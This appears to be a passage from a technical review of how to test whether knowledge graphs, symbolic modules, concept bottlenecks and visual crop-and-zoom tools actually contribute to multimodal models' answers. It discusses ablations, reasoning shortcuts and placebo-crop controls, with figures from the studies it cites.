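Ye and colleagues conclude that masking lets the system benefit from outside knowledge. However, most of the improvement depends on dropping slogans. Hiding the brand name in both the statements and the descriptions, the most direct way to stop word matching, had little effect by itself. Dropping slogans at random may also regularise the system, much as random cues did for HINT. The comparison doesn't include a system trained with dropped slogans but without descriptions, so it is unclear how much of the better ranking comes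 from the descriptions. The masks also didn't improve the system's first choice, which was correct in 65.4% of the 500-option tests without masks and 64.8% with them.

The weights are better evidence that something changed inside the system, because Ye and colleagues never trained it on the human judgements. But a high weight doesn't prove that a description affected the answer. Swapping the descriptions between advertisements at test time would test this more directly.

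### Entity vectors for knowledge-based VQA

A system can also add node content without edges. In *Improving and Diagnosing Knowledge-Based Visual Question Answering via Entity Enhanced Knowledge Injection* (Garcia-Olano, Onoe and Ghosh, 2021), the external source is a set of vectors representing Wikipedia entities. When the input mentions Barack Obama, for example, the system inserts his entity vector before the name. The vision-language model, LXMERT, learns to use these vectors while training on the questions.

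On KVQA, a dataset of questions about mostly rare Wikipedia entities in photographs, LXMERT scored 47.5% with the question alone, 50.3% with a caption as well and 52.8% with entity vectors added. Some of the last gain may come from telling the model who is in the picture, because this version took the entities' names from the dataset's own records and added them to the caption when the question didn't mention them. When Garcia-Olano and colleagues instead found the entities automatically in the question and caption, the best gain was 0.5 points. Two further runs would help separate the effect of the names from that of the vectors, one with the same names but no vectors, and one with each person's vector replaced by somebody else's.

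Accuracy improved most on questions that need several facts. In one of the five splits of the data, it rose from 65.5% with captions alone to 71.6% on these questions, and from 46.4% to 48.9% on questions that need one fact. One would expect this pattern if the vectors supplied facts, but having the right names could help in the same way.

On OK-VQA, the vectors made almost no difference when Garcia-Olano and colleagues filtered the entities carefully (43.7%, compared with 43.5% without vectors). With unfiltered entities, accuracy fell to 40.6%. In one KVQA example, the system inserted a vector for "Top Gun", probably the film rather than the US Navy school, and the model then gave a wrong answer about when the politician Duke Cunningham was born. Such errors show that the vectors can influence the model, but not that the model benefits from the facts in correct vectors.

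The paper also used two methods that estimate how much each part of the input contributed to an answer. Averaged over all versions, accuracy was higher when an inserted entity ranked among the five most important tokens. For the most accurate version, accuracy was lower in these cases, at 40% to 43% depending on the method. Questions where an entity ranked in the top five may differ in difficulty from the rest, so this is weaker evidence than changing the vectors and observing the answers.

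### Graph tests on newer models

Recent work on multimodal models more often removes a graph than corrupts it. *PhenoLIP* (2026), a medical vision-language model, averaged 75.0% when its knowledge encoder was trained on the full graph of symptoms and physical traits. The average fell by 0.53 points when the definitions were left out and by 0.48 when the links between traits were left out. The paper describes both as critical, but the drops are small, and a graph with shuffled links would better test whether the correct links matter.

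Some newer systems give the model a drawing of the graph. In *Graph Visualizations in Prompts for Knowledge Graph Question Answering* (2026), adding a drawing to the prompt raised the average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by 1.85 points (95% confidence interval 1.30 to 2.42). *ViSR-KGC* (2026), which predicts missing facts in a graph, became less accurate when the drawing and its text description were removed together, and also when only the drawing's layout changed. A new layout contains the same facts, so a drop in accuracy after corrupting a drawing may partly reflect a less readable picture. To control for this, the tester should redraw the true graph in the same style as the corrupted one.

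*Graph-to-Vision* (2025) has a good design for questions that require several drawn graphs. It removes some of the graphs or replaces them with unrelated graphs of the same type, while keeping the wording of the question exactly the same. It also runs the unchanged test twice to measure chance variation.

The closest recent equivalent of the ConceptNet experiment is in *Learning to Deny* (Abdullah, Azad and Rawat, 2026). The paper tests whether models can tell that an action is not happening in a video, for example when a person stands at a whiteboard with a marker but doesn't write. The prompt describes a graph in which people, objects and places lead to interactions, then to motion and finally to an action. The graph is a general scheme for reasoning about videos rather than a store of facts, but researchers can corrupt it in the same way.

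With no further training, the prompt raised the accuracy of one model, Ovis2.5-9B, by 7 to 23 points on six existing datasets where the listed action was never the right answer. But on the new benchmark, shuffling the graph's edges or removing some of its nodes made little difference to models that had not trained on such graphs. Much of the benefit may therefore come from the instruction to check for motion, regardless of what the graph contains. After Abdullah and colleagues trained smaller models on questions about the graph, the same corruptions lowered accuracy in most cases, so a model may need training before a graph's structure affects its answers.

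Text-only studies of newer language models also find little benefit from structure. *When Structure Doesn't Help* (2025) found that prompts without structural information usually did better than prompts with it, for both 7- and 13-billion-parameter models. *LLM as Graph Kernel* (2026) tested a model that classifies research papers with the help of linked papers. It scored 74.8% with the correct graph, 74.4% with links shuffled within each paper's part of the graph, 74.4% with no graph and 73.1% with graphs swapped between papers. The paper takes the last figure as proof that the gains depend on meaningful links. The drop does show that the model reads the linked papers' text. But compared with no graph, the correct graph raised the score by only 0.4 points, while swapped graphs lowered it by 1.3, so most of the difference between correct and swapped graphs comes from irrelevant papers misleading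 the model.

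## Testing whether symbolic modules do their stated job

A knowledge graph supplies facts, while a symbolic module carries out a step of the reasoning, such as counting objects or applying a traffic rule. Each module is named for its job, so people tend to read the sequence of modules as an explanation of how the system reached its answer. That explanation is accurate only if every module does what its name implies, and a correct answer doesn't prove that they all do.

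### Two designs

A neural module network turns a sentence into a small program and runs it on the image. Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020), in *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*, give the example "All the dogs are black", which becomes

equal(count(find[dogs]), count(filter[black](find[dogs])))

The program runs as follows:

1. "Find" gives each candidate box in the image a probability of containing a dog.
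2. "Filter" lowers the probability of boxes whose dog isn't black.
3. "Count" turns the probabilities into a number, once for all dogs and once for black dogs.
4. "Equal" compares the two numbers and outputs true or false.

The program fixes which modules run, whereas a tool runs only if the model calls it. But modules such as "find" and "filter" have to be trained to do their jobs, usually only on whether the final answer was right.

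In *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026) describe a neuro-symbolic predictor in which a neural network maps an image to concepts, such as "red light" and "pedestrian", and fixed rules derive a label from them, such as "stop". The training data usually contain only the labels, because annotating concepts is expensive. In newer systems such as *Concept-RuleNet* (2025), a vision-language model extracts the concepts, and the system builds its rules from related symbols.

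### Why removing a module is a weak test

Removing a module lowers accuracy if later steps need its output, even if the module doesn't do its stated job. Suppose "find" is meant to locate dogs but marks boxes in a pattern unrelated to them, and "count" has learned to decode that pattern. Removing "find" would lower accuracy, and a tester might wrongly conclude that it had been locating dogs.

The opposite mistake is also possible. For a sentence about two black dogs, the "find" module may already mark only the black ones, so removing "filter" would change nothing even though the system does distinguish black dogs from others.

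Retraining without a module doesn't show whether it did its stated job, because other modules can take over that job. Subramanian and colleagues also built a network for questions about text, with modules for sorting and comparing numbers. Its F1 score was 65.7 with these modules and 63.8 when trained without them. For a question about the longest touchdown, the network trained without them had to use its "find" module to pick out the longest one instead of listing them all. The small drop shows that the network could manage without the sorting and comparison modules, but it doesn't show what they did when they were present.

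### Comparing each module's output with the expected one

Subramanian and colleagues therefore checked the modules' outputs directly. In their visual task, NLVR2, a model decides whether a sentence correctly describes a pair of images. The researchers supplied the correct program for each sentence, so translation errors couldn't count against the modules. For 536 examples, experts drew the boxes that "find", "filter" and two modules for relations between objects should have selected.

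A module selects a box if it gives the box a probability above 0.5. A selected box matches a drawn one if the area they share is more than half of the area they cover together. Precision is the share of selected boxes that match a drawn box, and recall is the share of drawn boxes that the module found. For each example, the faithfulness score is

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

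and the reported score is the average over examples. The highest possible average was 0.89, because the modules could choose only among boxes that an object detector had proposed.

| Version of the network | Accuracy, % | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible "count" module | 71.2 | 0.11 |
| "Count" only adds up the probabilities | 68.4 | 0.28 |
| Restricted "count" module | 69.6 | 0.28 |
| Restricted, and each module receives only its own words | 67.3 | 0.33 |
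| Restricted, with extra training for "find" and "filter" | 69.6 | 0.36 |
| Restricted, with both changes | 68.7 | 0.47 |

The flexible version came within half a point of the 71.7% scored by LXMERT, a model without modules, even though its own modules rarely did their stated jobs. In one example, it correctly counted three objects despite a meaningless "find" output. Its "count" module, unlike the restricted one, received the image features as well as the probabilities, so it could find the objects itself.

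The extra training used labelled boxes from another dataset, with questions such as "Are there any red cars?" It raised faithfulness from 0.28 to 0.36 without reducing accuracy. Limiting each module to its own words addressed a different problem. In a sentence about llamas eating, the model's representation of "llamas" also carried information about "eating". The "find" module selected no llamas, presumably because none of them were eating, but it selected the right boxes when the other words were removed from its input.

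Together, the changes raised faithfulness from 0.11 to 0.47 and lowered accuracy by 2.5 points. Even the best version reached only about half of the possible 0.89, partly because of rare objects. For "find", the average score was 0.71 on dogs and 0.05 on safety pins. Things like grass and water are also hard to draw a box around, so a low score doesn't always mean that the module failed.

Averaging precision and recall separately can also hide how rarely both are good on the same example. The flexible and restricted versions had the same average recall (0.39) and nearly the same average precision (0.39 and 0.37), but F1 was 0.11 for the flexible version and 0.28 for the restricted one. The flexible version must rarely have had good precision and good recall together.

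Testing a network on new kinds of programs requires no annotation of module outputs, but it is an unreliable substitute for checking those outputs, because more faithful modules do not always do better on new programs. On NLVR2, the least faithful of three versions tended to do best. In the text network, however, supervising the modules raised F1 from 32.3 to 78.3 when the training questions asked for maximums and the test questions for minimums.

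### Reasoning shortcuts

In a neuro-symbolic predictor, the rules do their job by design, so the doubt concerns the concepts. A reasoning shortcut occurs when a predictor gives accurate labels that obey the rules but has grounded its concepts incorrectly, meaning that it has connected their names with the wrong things in the image. In the formal definition, a predictor with weights θ has learned a shortcut if

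L(θ) = max L(θ′) and p_θ(C | X) ≠ p*(G | X)

where L is the average log-probability that the predictor gives to the correct training labels, and the maximum is over all possible weights θ′. X is the image, C stands for the predicted concepts and G for the true ones. The first condition means that no other weights would fit the labels better, so further training on the same labels gives the predictor no reason to change. The second means that its concepts are wrong.

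Marconato and colleagues illustrate this with a car that must stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian, and otherwise may go. A network that swapped the two concepts would still follow this rule, but it could break the table's second rule, under which an ambulance in an emergency may pass red lights but must still stop for pedestrians.

| What is in the scene | What the network reports | Correct action | Predicted action | Correct action, emergency | Predicted action, emergency |
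|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Neither | Go | Go | Go | Go |
| Red light only | Pedestrian only | Stop | Stop | Go | Stop |
| Pedestrian only | Red light only | Stop | Stop | Stop | Go |
| Both | Both | Stop | Stop | Stop | Stop |

If the four scenes are equally common, the predictor always chooses the right action under the original rule, although it gets each concept right in only half of the scenes. Under the emergency rule, its accuracy falls to 50%, and one of its errors sends the ambulance towards a pedestrian. A predictor with correct concepts would make no errors under either rule.

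The example also shows that a removal test can miss the swap if the tester measures only accuracy. If the tester fixes the "red light" output at "no", a correct predictor fails when there is only a red light, and the swapped one fails when there is only a pedestrian. Accuracy under the original rule falls to 75% in both cases, so the tester would have to look at which scene went wrong to tell them apart.

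The swap is acceptable if people need only accurate actions under the original rule. It becomes a problem when they rely on the concepts themselves, for example to explain why the car stopped or to reuse the network with other rules.

### When labels are enough to identify the concepts

During training, a typical predictor computes the probability of stopping as

p(stop) = p(red light only) + p(pedestrian only) + p(both)

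Training raises this sum for images labelled "stop", and it makes no difference which of the three terms grows. More images of the same four scenes would not help.

*Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (Marconato, Teso and Passerini, 2023) shows how to count the mappings from true concept combinations to reported ones that cause no label errors, when the training data include every combination. If n_y combinations lead to label y, the count is the product of n_y^n_y over all labels. One combination leads to "go" and three lead to "stop", so there are 1¹ × 3³ = 27 mappings, of which one is correct and 26 are shortcuts. Requiring that the network can reconstruct the image from its concepts rules out mappings that merge different combinations, but leaves 1! × 3! = 6, including the swap.

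With an unrestricted network and no other information, labels therefore identify the concepts only if each label follows from a single combination. Restricting the network can relax this condition. If the "red light" output could depend only on red lights and the "pedestrian" output only on pedestrians, only the correct one of the 27 mappings would remain. That separation is hard to guarantee when both appear in the same photograph.

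A predictor is less likely to learn a shortcut if it reads each digit separately. If it learns to read handwritten digits only from their sums, using the same network for each picture, it must give two 3s the same value. Since their sum is 6, that value must be 3. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, trained three kinds of predictor on all pairs of digits and kept only models that fitted the labels almost perfectly. Depending on the kind of predictor, 83% to 100% of these models had learned a shortcut when the network read both digits together, but none had when it read them separately.

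The training data also have to cover enough combinations. When trained on only 16 of the 100 possible digit pairs, one predictor that read the digits separately had an F1 score of 99.3% on the sums but 0.2% on the digits. Adding a second task can make up for missing data, because few wrong readings fit both tasks. On another small set of digit pairs, the same kind of predictor scored 0.0% on the digits after learning sums, 76.1% after learning products and 99.8% after learning both.

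### Looking for shortcuts before training

A tester can search for alternative mappings before training. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) uses a logic solver to list every mapping that satisfies the rules. In one example, four outputs stand for the digits 0 to 3, and the rules require the first and last to add up to 3 and the middle two to add up to 3. Eight one-to-one mappings satisfy these rules. Takemura and colleagues write that fixing one of the middle outputs at 1 leaves four mappings, but it should leave two. The other middle output must then be 2, so only the first and last outputs can still swap 0 and 3.

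They also prove that checking for swaps of two concepts isn't enough, because three or more concepts can rotate among themselves. The full check is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast on all large sets of rules.

Xu (2026), in *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries*, points out that part of this theory assumes all concepts share one set of values, which isn't true of colours and shapes. Xu extended the theory and tested its predictions of where shortcuts occur. In a set of digit arithmetic tasks, it predicted shortcuts for only one result, where a zero makes the other digits irrelevant to a product. All 94 shortcuts in 40,000 checks of trained models occurred there. When Xu changed the rule so that 7 played the role of 0, the shortcuts moved with it. Many of them may still have been ordinary reading errors, since the models averaged 9.4 shortcuts per training run and independent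 misreadings of single digits would have produced about 6.2.

### Measuring concept accuracy

The most direct test of a trained predictor is to compare its concepts with annotations. *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024) presents rsbench, a collection of arithmetic, logic and driving tasks known to allow shortcuts. It includes concept annotations for this comparison and a program that counts the possible shortcuts in most of the tasks.

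DeepProbLog, a widely used neuro-symbolic predictor, had an F1 score of 0.94 for sums but 0.06 for digits on the rsbench version of the digit-addition task with 16 digit pairs. On computer-generated traffic scenes, it scored 0.80 for actions and 0.49 for concepts.

rsbench also measures concept collapse, the share of concept combinations in the test that the model never reports. High collapse suggests that the model has merged several concepts into one. Low collapse is weaker evidence, because the swapped driving predictor reports every combination and would have a collapse of zero. On a task with patterns of coloured shapes, another predictor, Logic Tensor Networks, had a collapse of 0.00 and a concept score of only 0.35. A confusion matrix, which counts how often the model reports each concept for each true one, would show such a swap immediately. It can also show a failure that an average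 hides. The predictor that scored 76.1% on digits after learning products never recognised one of the digits.

Choosing models by label accuracy can favour the one that is worse at predicting concepts. On BDD-OIA, a set of real driving images, Marconato and colleagues found that training DeepProbLog with concept annotations raised its concept score from 39.4% to 60.5% but lowered its action score from 71.4% to 68.2%. The annotations for many images also wrongly omitted the concepts needed to predict a left turn, and the models learned to leave those concepts out. Testers should check a sample of the annotations before trusting a concept score.

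Recent work tries to use very few annotations. Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, label one image per concept and have the network classify new images by their similarity to these. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) explains that this can work because one labelled image per digit breaks the tie left by the sums. The table gives DeepProbLog's concept scores from Andolfi and Giunchiglia. The comparison model in the third column didn't classify by similarity. It trained on the labelled images before the main training, with altered copies added on the first two tasks.

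| Task | No concept labels | Trained on the labelled images first | Classified by similarity to them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sums of digits, 16 pairs | 0.04 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| Patterns of coloured shapes | 0.25 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Real driving images (BDD-OIA) | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.16 |

On the coloured shapes, nearly all the gain came from having the labels, and the similarity method added only 0.03. On the driving images, the concepts remained poor even with 126 labelled images. DeepProbLog's score without concept labels is far below the 39.4% reported in 2023 on the same dataset, so the set-ups must differ. Testers should therefore rerun the baseline instead of copying its score from another paper.

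*Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) uses digit accuracy as its main measure, ahead of how well the model satisfies the rules. Systems built on vision-language models don't always report a comparable measure. *Synthesizing Visual Concepts as Vision-Language Programs* (2025), for example, judges its programs by how accurately they classify test images. A pre-trained model already connects "red light" with red lights to some extent, so it is less likely to swap concepts completely than a network that learns only from labels. But a program chosen to fit six or ten example images may still rely on the wrong concept, and classification accuracy alone may not reveal the error.

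### Intervening on a concept

A tester can also change a concept by hand and observe the label. Concept bottleneck models allow this at test time because they predict named concepts first and then derive the label from them. But if the predictor uses fixed rules, setting "red light" to "yes" always produces "stop", which shows that the rules work but not whether the network can recognise a red light.

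Replacing a predicted concept with its true value is more informative. When the scene contains only a pedestrian, the swapped predictor reports only a red light. If the tester corrects only the "red light" value, changing it to "no", the rules receive neither concept and output "go". Correcting the red-light value in all four scenes lowers accuracy from 100% to 75%, but would change nothing if the predictor's concepts were correct. A true value that makes the answer worse is therefore a strong sign of a shortcut. Correcting both concepts at once would hide the shortcut, because the rules would receive only true values.

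The tester can also edit the image, for example by removing the pedestrian and nothing else. Only the "pedestrian" output should change. This test needs no access to the rules, and it can find a swap that leaves every label correct. The generator for the traffic scenes in rsbench chooses the concepts before it draws the image, so a tester could use it to make pairs of images that differ in one concept. With real photographs, the edit may leave traces that affect the network, so a control edit elsewhere in the picture is worthwhile.

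### New rules and new data

Without concept annotations, the tester can keep the trained network and change the rules, as in the ambulance example. When Bortolotti and colleagues applied the emergency rule to their traffic scenes, DeepProbLog's action score fell from 0.80 to 0.62 and that of Logic Tensor Networks fell from 0.82 to 0.72. The score for Logic Tensor Networks dropped less even though their concept score was slightly lower (0.46 compared with 0.49). The size of the drop depends on which concepts a predictor has confused and whether the new rule treats them differently. A rule that required the car to sound its horn for either a red light or a pedestrian would not reveal that a network had swapped the two.

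The comparison is fair only for systems that can accept the new rule. A plain neural network fell from 0.93 to 0.47 in the same test, but it maps images directly to actions and has no separate rules to replace, so it would probably have failed even if it had recognised every object. A useful control is to apply the new rule to the annotated concepts of a small sample, which should give a perfect score if the rule and the labels are correct.

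Testing a network on new data can expose a shortcut even when the rule stays the same. Suppose a network trained on a few sums misclassifies 4 as 9 and 8 as 3. It gets 4 + 8 right because 9 + 3 is also 12, but it would give 18 for 4 + 4. The test pairs should be new combinations of digits from the training data, since an unfamiliar digit could cause errors for a different reason.

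## Testing gains from visual tools and search

The model decides when to search the web or call a visual tool, such as one that enlarges part of a picture. It may rarely call a tool, or call it and then answer without using the result.

Developers often teach tool use by reinforcement learning, rewarding the model when its final answer is right. This training can also make the model better at answering without the tool. A tester who compares the trained model using its tool with the original model would credit the tool with that improvement too.

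The most detailed attempt to separate them is MED (Measure, Explain, Diagnose), a framework from *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The paper studies a crop-and-zoom tool. The model gives the coordinates of a rectangle and receives an enlarged view of that part of the picture, which may make small text or a distant object easier to make out.

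### How MED divides a gain

Ma, Zhang and colleagues saved a copy of the model (a checkpoint) every 80 training steps. They ran each checkpoint with and without the tool. In the tool-free run, the prompt doesn't mention the tool. In the tool-available run, the prompt describes the tool and the model may call it.

Write F(t) for tool-free accuracy at checkpoint t, W(t) for accuracy with the tool available, and G(t) for the gap W(t) − F(t). Then

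W(t) − W(0) = [F(t) − F(0)] + [G(t) − G(0)]

The left side is the total change since training began. The first bracket is the tool-free change, and the second is the tool-induced change.

Suppose a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly without the tool before training and 52 with it. At a later checkpoint, it answers 60 without the tool and 66 with it. Accuracy with the tool has risen by 14 points, of which 10 are tool-free and 4 are tool-induced, since the gain from using the tool grew from 2 points to 6.

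MED then examines the 6-point gap at the later checkpoint. It counts gains and harms as usual, but also records whether the model called the tool. The figures are again invented.

| | Model called the tool | Model did not call it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong in the tool-free run (40 questions) | 25 questions, 8 now right | 15 questions, 2 now right |
| Right in the tool-free run (60 questions) | 30 questions, 3 now wrong | 30 questions, 1 now wrong |

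The gap is the gain with a call, plus the gain without one, minus the two corresponding harms:

8 + 2 − 3 − 1 = 6

The paper calls changes that occur without a tool call "schema" gain and harm, after the tool description (the schema) in the prompt. The different prompt is the likely cause of these changes, because the tool never ran and so produced no crop.

Each of the four parts is also a product of three factors. The gain from calls, for example, is the share of questions that the model gets wrong alone, times how often it calls the tool on them, times how often it is then right:

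0.40 × 0.625 × 0.32 = 0.08

The factors help explain why a part changes. If further training halved the number of questions the model gets wrong without the tool, the gain from calls would fall from 8 points to 4, even if the model used the tool as well as before.

A gain that comes with a tool call is still weak evidence that the crop helped, because the prompt has also changed and a model that calls a tool usually writes more reasoning before it answers. Ma, Zhang and colleagues asked both people and Gemini 3 Pro whether the call was useful in each of the 269 such gains at the end of training. Both agreed that it was in 174 of one model's 187 gains (93%) and 52 of the other's 82 (63%). The crop therefore plausibly helped in most cases, but only a test with a placebo crop could show whether the answers depended on the real one.

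### What the models learned

The experiment used Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B. Only Qwen3-VL-8B had earlier training with this tool. Most questions in the six benchmarks (V\*, two versions of HR-Bench and three levels of VisualProbe) are about small details in large pictures. The table gives average accuracy in percent and the changes in percentage points.

| Model | Tool-free, before and after | Tool available, before and after | Tool-free change | Tool-induced change |
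|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 48.4 → 63.4 | 41.9 → 65.4 | +15.0 | +8.4 |
| Qwen3-VL | 53.0 → 69.3 | 61.2 → 74.2 | +16.3 | −3.3 |

MED summarises training by adding up the absolute size of each kind of change over all checkpoints. The tool's share of the total was 0.30 for Qwen2.5-VL and 0.22 for Qwen3-VL. Ma, Zhang and colleagues conclude that most of the improvement came from the models' own abilities.

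The conclusion is sound, but the 22% share doesn't mean that the tool supplied 22% of Qwen3-VL's improvement. That model's tool-induced change was negative, because the tool added 8.2 points before training and only 4.9 after it. For Qwen2.5-VL, the change was positive, mainly because the tool stopped reducing accuracy. Its effect went from a loss of 6.4 points before training to a gain of 2.0 afterwards.

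A second experiment repeated the training without any tool. Qwen2.5-VL's tool-free accuracy ended at 64.4%, compared with 63.6% after training with the tool. For Qwen3-VL, the figures were 67.8% and 68.1%. (The scores after tool training differ slightly from those in the table because the paper reports them separately.) Evidently, the models did not need practice with the tool to improve their tool-free accuracy.

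This run is also a fairer baseline. Qwen2.5-VL scored about 65% when trained and tested with the tool, only a point more than when trained without it. The difference for Qwen3-VL was about 6 points, but that model could already use the tool before the experiment.

Training mostly reduced the harm from tool calls. When Qwen2.5-VL called the tool on a question it could answer alone, it answered incorrectly 39.8% of the time before training and 4.4% afterwards. For Qwen3-VL, the rate fell from 15.7% to 6.8%. On questions the models could not answer alone, the share of calls that led to a correct answer rose from 9.7% to 13.2% for Qwen2.5-VL and fell from 41.1% to 36.6% for Qwen3-VL. The confidence intervals before and after training overlap for both models.

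Those last figures may understate what the models learned, because the questions they still fail without the tool get harder as training goes on. Ma, Zhang and colleagues therefore also tracked the questions that each model had failed without the tool at the start. Tool calls on these questions succeeded much more often after training, but by then the model could answer some of them without the tool. On the questions it failed without the tool both before and after training, the success rate of tool calls improved little.

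The researchers also examined 370 of these persistent failures, which Qwen2.5-VL still got wrong with the tool available. The model called the tool in only 99 of them. In 52 of those it cropped the wrong place, in 37 it cropped the right place but still answered wrongly, and in 10 the detail remained hard to see. The researchers sampled 100 of the failures without a call and judged that the model should have called the tool in 82. If that sample is typical, missed calls account for about 60% of the 370 failures. Forcing a call on these questions would show how many the model could answer correctly with the tool.

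These results cover one tool and two related models. *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection* (2026) found a similar pattern in DeepEyes, another model that crops images. Its tool-free accuracy on V\* rose from 71.9% to 83.3% during training with the tool. However, *Learning to Zoom Efficiently with a Contrastive Curriculum* (2026) found that every InternVL and Gemma model trained with a zoom tool did worse than the no-tool baseline when tested without the tool, possibly because they had come to depend on it. The tool's share of the gain could also be larger for web search, which can supply facts missing from both the image and the model's weights.

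### Which run counts as off

The tool-free run removes both the tool and its description. A tester might instead keep the description and forbid the model to use the tool, so that the prompts match more closely. Ma, Zhang and colleagues tried this before training and got very different results. The table gives average accuracy on the six benchmarks.

| Run | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of the tool | 48.4 | 53.0 |
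| Tool described, use forbidden | 42.6 | 40.0 |
| Tool available | 42.2 | 61.2 |

For Qwen3-VL, accuracy with the tool is 8.2 points higher than in the tool-free run and 21.2 points higher than in the run that forbids the tool's use. Showing the model a tool it can't use therefore lowers its accuracy by 13.0 points. On V\* alone, the choice of baseline changes the tool's apparent benefit from 7.4 points to 33.0. For Qwen2.5-VL, the tool lowers accuracy by 6.2 points in one comparison and by 0.4 in the other.

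Ma, Zhang and colleagues reject the forbidden run as a baseline because it would count recovery from an artificial restriction as a gain from the tool. That is right for a developer deciding whether to add the tool, though the forbidden run more closely resembles a tool that has stopped working. Leaving the tool running and changing what it returns is a better test of whether the returned images matter.

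### Whether the crop shows the right thing

A tester can first check whether a tool call returned anything relevant. In *CodeV*, Hou, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o each crop with the question and asked whether the crop clearly showed anything the question mentioned. A run passed if at least one crop did. Among runs that answered correctly on V\*, only 57% of DeepEyes's and 43% of Pixel-Reasoner's passed.

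They then trained CodeV, a model that writes short programs to crop and edit images, rewarding it for useful crops as well as correct answers. Each table cell shows accuracy, followed by the percentage of all questions that the model answered correctly with a relevant crop.

| Model | V\* | HR-Bench 4K | HR-Bench 8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 84.8 / 49.7 | 73.1 / 24.7 | 69.1 / 6.7 |
| Pixel-Reasoner | 79.6 / 34.1 | 70.1 / 20.1 | 68.5 / 7.6 |
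| Thyme | 82.7 / 7.0 | 76.8 / 1.0 | 71.2 / 1.2 |
| CodeV | 84.8 / 68.0 | 76.1 / 33.5 | 71.3 / 13.3 |

CodeV and DeepEyes have the same accuracy on V\*, but CodeV found the right part of the picture far more often. Some of that lead is expected, because CodeV's training reward came from a different judge that used almost the same criterion as this measure. The measure also counts missing crops together with bad ones. Thyme scored low mainly because it called a tool in fewer than 10% of its runs.

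In *FaithEyes* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026), the model judges after each cropping call whether the returned image helps with the question. The judgement goes into the input for the next step, and the system discards images judged unhelpful. The training reward also rises with the share of helpful calls.

Discarding images can inflate the paper's measure, which counts only correct answers with at least one returned image. If a run's only crop was bad and the system discards it, that run is no longer counted. Wang, Xing and colleagues therefore repeated the test with every image kept. For the 8-billion-parameter version of FaithEyes on HR-Bench 8K, a larger model found a helpful image in 91.2% of the counted runs with discarding and 70.8% without. The larger model had also written explanations for FaithEyes's training data, so it is not a fully independent judge.

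With all images kept, the 7-billion-parameter version had a helpful image in 86.7% of counted runs on V\*, 76.2% on HR-Bench 4K and 53.1% on HR-Bench 8K. When the researchers trained it without the judgements or the adjusted reward, these figures fell to 72.2%, 33.5% and 4.6%. Average accuracy on the three benchmarks fell only from 79.4% to 76.1%, so most correct answers apparently did not require a relevant crop.

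The judgements may help by revealing the answer rather than by assessing the crops. Each comes with an explanation, which can contain the answer. One example in the prompt, for a question about the colour of a shirt, mentions that the shirt is white. Adding a larger model's judgements to Thyme without retraining it raised accuracy on V\* by 3.1 points, but some of that rise could come from the larger model's answers reaching Thyme as text. Passing on only the word "helpful" or "unhelpful" would control for this.

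### Whether the answer depends on the crop

A relevant crop may have no effect on the answer. To test this, Hou and colleagues took all the images that tools returned on the V\* benchmark and either removed them or replaced them with a masked image, random noise or a crop from elsewhere in the picture. The final answer changed in 8.0% to 9.6% of CodeV's runs, 4.7% to 5.8% of DeepEyes's and 1.0% to 4.2% of Pixel-Reasoner's, depending on the change made.

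They conclude that CodeV relies on its tool. Its later actions changed in 24% to 51% of runs, so it evidently reacted to the images. But more than 90% of its final answers stayed the same, and Hou and colleagues report that it often switched to reasoning without the tool. Some of the changes in its answers may also have been due to chance.

Counting changed answers also doesn't show whether accuracy fell. Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, measured accuracy with no tool, with real crops and with random crops of the same shape. The table gives their results on V\* for five of the six models.

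| Model | No tool | Real crops | Random crops |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 83.3 | 83.3 | 83.8 |
| Thyme | 80.2 | 83.2 | 82.2 |
| Pixel-Reasoner | 81.2 | 84.8 | 82.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.2 | 91.1 | 30.4 |
| Mini-o3 | 82.3 | 87.8 | 23.6 |

Thyme gained 3.0 points with the tool and 2.0 points when the tool returned random crops. On another benchmark, MME-RealWorld-Lite, it scored 48.9% with no tool, 55.2% with real crops and 56.2% with random ones, so the content of the crops explains none of that gain. If Thyme called its tool as rarely here as in the CodeV study, much of the gain may come from the different prompt.

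Mini-o3's content effect is 64.2 points, but using the tool raised accuracy by only 5.5 points over the tool-free run. When a random crop didn't match its request, the model often called the tool again, and 84.8% of its runs reached the call limit. Requiring an answer at that point recovered only some of the lost accuracy. The content effect therefore reflects both the loss of useful evidence and a loop of repeated calls that would not occur in normal use.

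To avoid such loops, Wang, Peng and colleagues also swapped one crop at a time. They kept everything before it the same, then read the model's probabilities for the answer options straight after the real or the random crop. Their measure is

Visual Evidence Gain = g(real crop) − g(random crop)

where g is the probability of the correct option minus that of the most likely wrong one. On V\*, a real crop raised DeepEyes's g by an average of 0.41, but a random crop raised it by 0.36. Nearly all of the apparent benefit came with any crop at all. For Qwen3-VL-8B, a real crop raised g by 0.20 and a random one by almost nothing, so the content mattered. However, 64% of that model's calls came when g was already above 0.95 and the crop had little left to add.

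They then sorted whole runs into groups. Runs with at least one useful crop and no sign of excessive calling made up 20.9% of Qwen3-VL-8B's runs and contributed 7.6 points to an overall gain of 6.9, with small losses in the other groups. This supports the paper's claim that a minority of runs produces the gain, but the result follows partly from how the groups were defined, because a crop counts as useful only if it moves the model towards the correct answer.

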